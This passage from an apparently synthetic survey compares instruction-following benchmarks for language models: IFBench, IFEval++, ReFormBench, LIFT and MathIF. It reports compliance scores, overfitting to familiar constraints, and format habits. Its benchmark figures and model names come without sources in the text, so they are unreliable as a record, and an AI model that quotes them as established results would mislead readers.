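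KCIF checks only the final answer, so a model could do badly on ReasonIF and still do well on KCIF. ReasonIF matters more to people who want to audit or control the reasoning than to people who only need a correctly formatted answer.

### Familiar constraints and unfamiliar ones

A high compliance score may reflect training on the test's own constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* introduced IFBench to check for this, using 300 prompts with 58 constraints that are not in IFEval, such as keeping a ratio of two statements to every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, although some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint, meaning that they followed those better than new ones.

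The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers deliberately included difficult constraints. Their training experiments are more direct evidence. In one, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 29 other constraints plus 5 to 25 of IFEval's. Using all of IFEval's constraints gave the best score on IFEval, but the number used had less effect on IFBench. The researchers also varied the numbers inside constraints. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences would be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on different ranges from the test did worse than models trained on the same ranges.

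Training on checkable constraints can also make replies worse in other ways. It raised one model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares the general quality of replies, from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models trained this way tend to prioritize the word rule over the recipe.

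KCIF partly avoids this problem because, for most of its instructions, a model gets no point unless it gives the right answer. But its 13 attached instructions are public, so a developer could train a model on them. A high score would then be weaker evidence of how well the model follows other instructions.

### Ten versions of the same request

A model may also follow an instruction in one wording and fail when the wording changes slightly. IFEval++ tests for this by adding nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reword the request, three add a further request, and three change a detail of the task or constraint, such as changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions.

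*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* reports results for 46 models. GPT-5 was the most consistent, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on the groups of ten. Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model, fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.0% to 22.2%.

GPT-5 failed at least one of the ten prompts in about a fifth of the groups, which doesn't mean that it failed a fifth of the new prompts. If it had passed each prompt independently with probability 95.9%, it would have passed whole groups only 66% of the time ($0.959^{10}\approx0.66$). Its higher score suggests that its failures were concentrated in certain groups. A user who sends many similar requests should still expect some to fail, even if the model handled the first one correctly.

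Extra requests lowered the pass rate more than rewording did. Llama-3.3-70B passed the original and all three rewordings in 88.9% of groups, but the original and all three versions with an extra request in only 80.0%. The researchers call these extra requests distractors, the same term Murthy and colleagues use for KCIF's no-effect instructions. In IFEval++, the model should carry out the distractor as well, although the program checks only the original constraints, whereas in KCIF it should recognise that the distractor doesn't apply.

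### Requests that go against a model's usual format

Murthy and colleagues suggested that models print labels instead of answer texts partly because training has over-fitted them to certain formats. Gao, Li and colleagues measured the effect of such habits in *ReFormBench*, a benchmark from October 2026. They had each model answer 910 questions with no format instructions and recorded features of the replies, such as headings, bullet points and closing offers of help. They then asked the questions again with three format constraints at a time, using 5,000 prompts in all.

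A ban on bullet points requires a model to change its format only if it used them in its first reply. The model doesn't see that reply when it answers again, so the test measures whether it can depart from its usual format, not whether it can edit existing text.

Gao and colleagues report how often a model met all three constraints in a prompt. They also report how often it met a contrary request, meaning one that opposed its habit, in every prompt where that request appeared for the same question. The last column applies this stricter rule to sets of three contrary requests:

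| Model | All three constraints in a prompt | One contrary request, every time | Three contrary requests, every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.82% | 80.22% | 50.02% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.99% | 78.55% | 46.42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.08% | 78.28% | 43.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.09% | 63.74% | 22.00% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.81% | 61.96% | 20.55% |

The scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary requests, because the researchers discarded the prompts that were easiest for models. They are also less certain than KCIF's results, which a program checked. Here, two AI models judged every reply and disagreed on 12% of verdicts, and the researchers settled only about a third of those disagreements by hand.

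Habit explains only part of the failures. When Qwen3.6-27B received the constraints one at a time, it met 86.8% of those that went against its habits and 91.3% of those that didn't. A model can fail a request that fits its habits because the request may also specify details, such as the number of headings.

As in MathIF, a reminder helped. When Gao and colleagues added a general instruction to list the constraints, plan the reply and check it before answering, Qwen3.5-9B met all three constraints on 65.2% of prompts, up from 52.8%. This suggests that many of its earlier failures weren't due to a lack of ability.

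### The strongest models of late 2026

Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a current ranking from an independent testing company, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 follow with 82.9%, a difference of about one prompt in 300. These scores are far above those of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original IFBench paper, although OpenAI's o3 was already ahead of both. Some of the improvement may come from the kind of specialised training that IFBench was meant to expose, because its constraints have been public since 2025, along with a set of related constraints for training.

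Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tested recent models on writing documents. In some tasks, each constraint applied to one section, such as writing the section on history in German. In others, every constraint applied to the whole document. The scores are weighted averages of the requirements met, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
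|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models met nearly all the requirements for individual sections, even with many constraints in one prompt. The whole-document scores are harder to interpret because GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, matched GPT-5.5 and beat GPT-5.6 Sol. Something other than general ability must strongly affect those scores. An AI judge also marked some of the requirements, and its agreement with people was only moderate (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

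In *Claude Fable 5*, the blogger 3h4x (2026) gave two Claude models 30 prompts that asked for only the answer, such as a piece of code. Fable 5 never added anything to the answer. Opus 4.8 failed eight prompts, and in four of those it gave a correct answer after one unwanted opening line. The test is too small to rank the models, but it shows that a strong model can still fail a simple format instruction when its answer is correct.

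### Which of KCIF's findings still hold

In March 2026, KCIF's public leaderboard listed no model newer than 2024, so other tests have to serve as an indirect check on its results.

KCIF found that even the best models lose much of their score on simple instructions. That is probably out of date for the easiest ones, such as printing an answer in capitals. GPT-5 met every constraint in 95.9% of IFEval's prompts, and the best models in LIFT came close to a perfect score on single sections. It is less certain that the finding is out of date for reversal and alternate case, because none of these scores measures them separately. Letter case was among the constraint types on which LIFT's models differed most.

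Newer results support the finding that a larger model doesn't always follow instructions better. Qwen3-14B met all the constraints on a MathIF problem more often than Qwen3-32B did, and it more often passed all ten versions of an IFEval++ prompt. The newer results also support the distinction between knowing an answer and giving it as requested. With constraints attached, QwQ-32B solved 69% of MathIF's problems but met all the constraints on only 40%.

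The evidence that models overfit to familiar formats is mixed. IFBench's training experiments support the general idea, but the habits that ReFormBench measured lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score by only 4.5 points when the model received one constraint at a time. It is still unsettled whether instructions that have no effect distract models, as KCIF claims, because the extra requests in IFEval++ do apply and give the model more to do.
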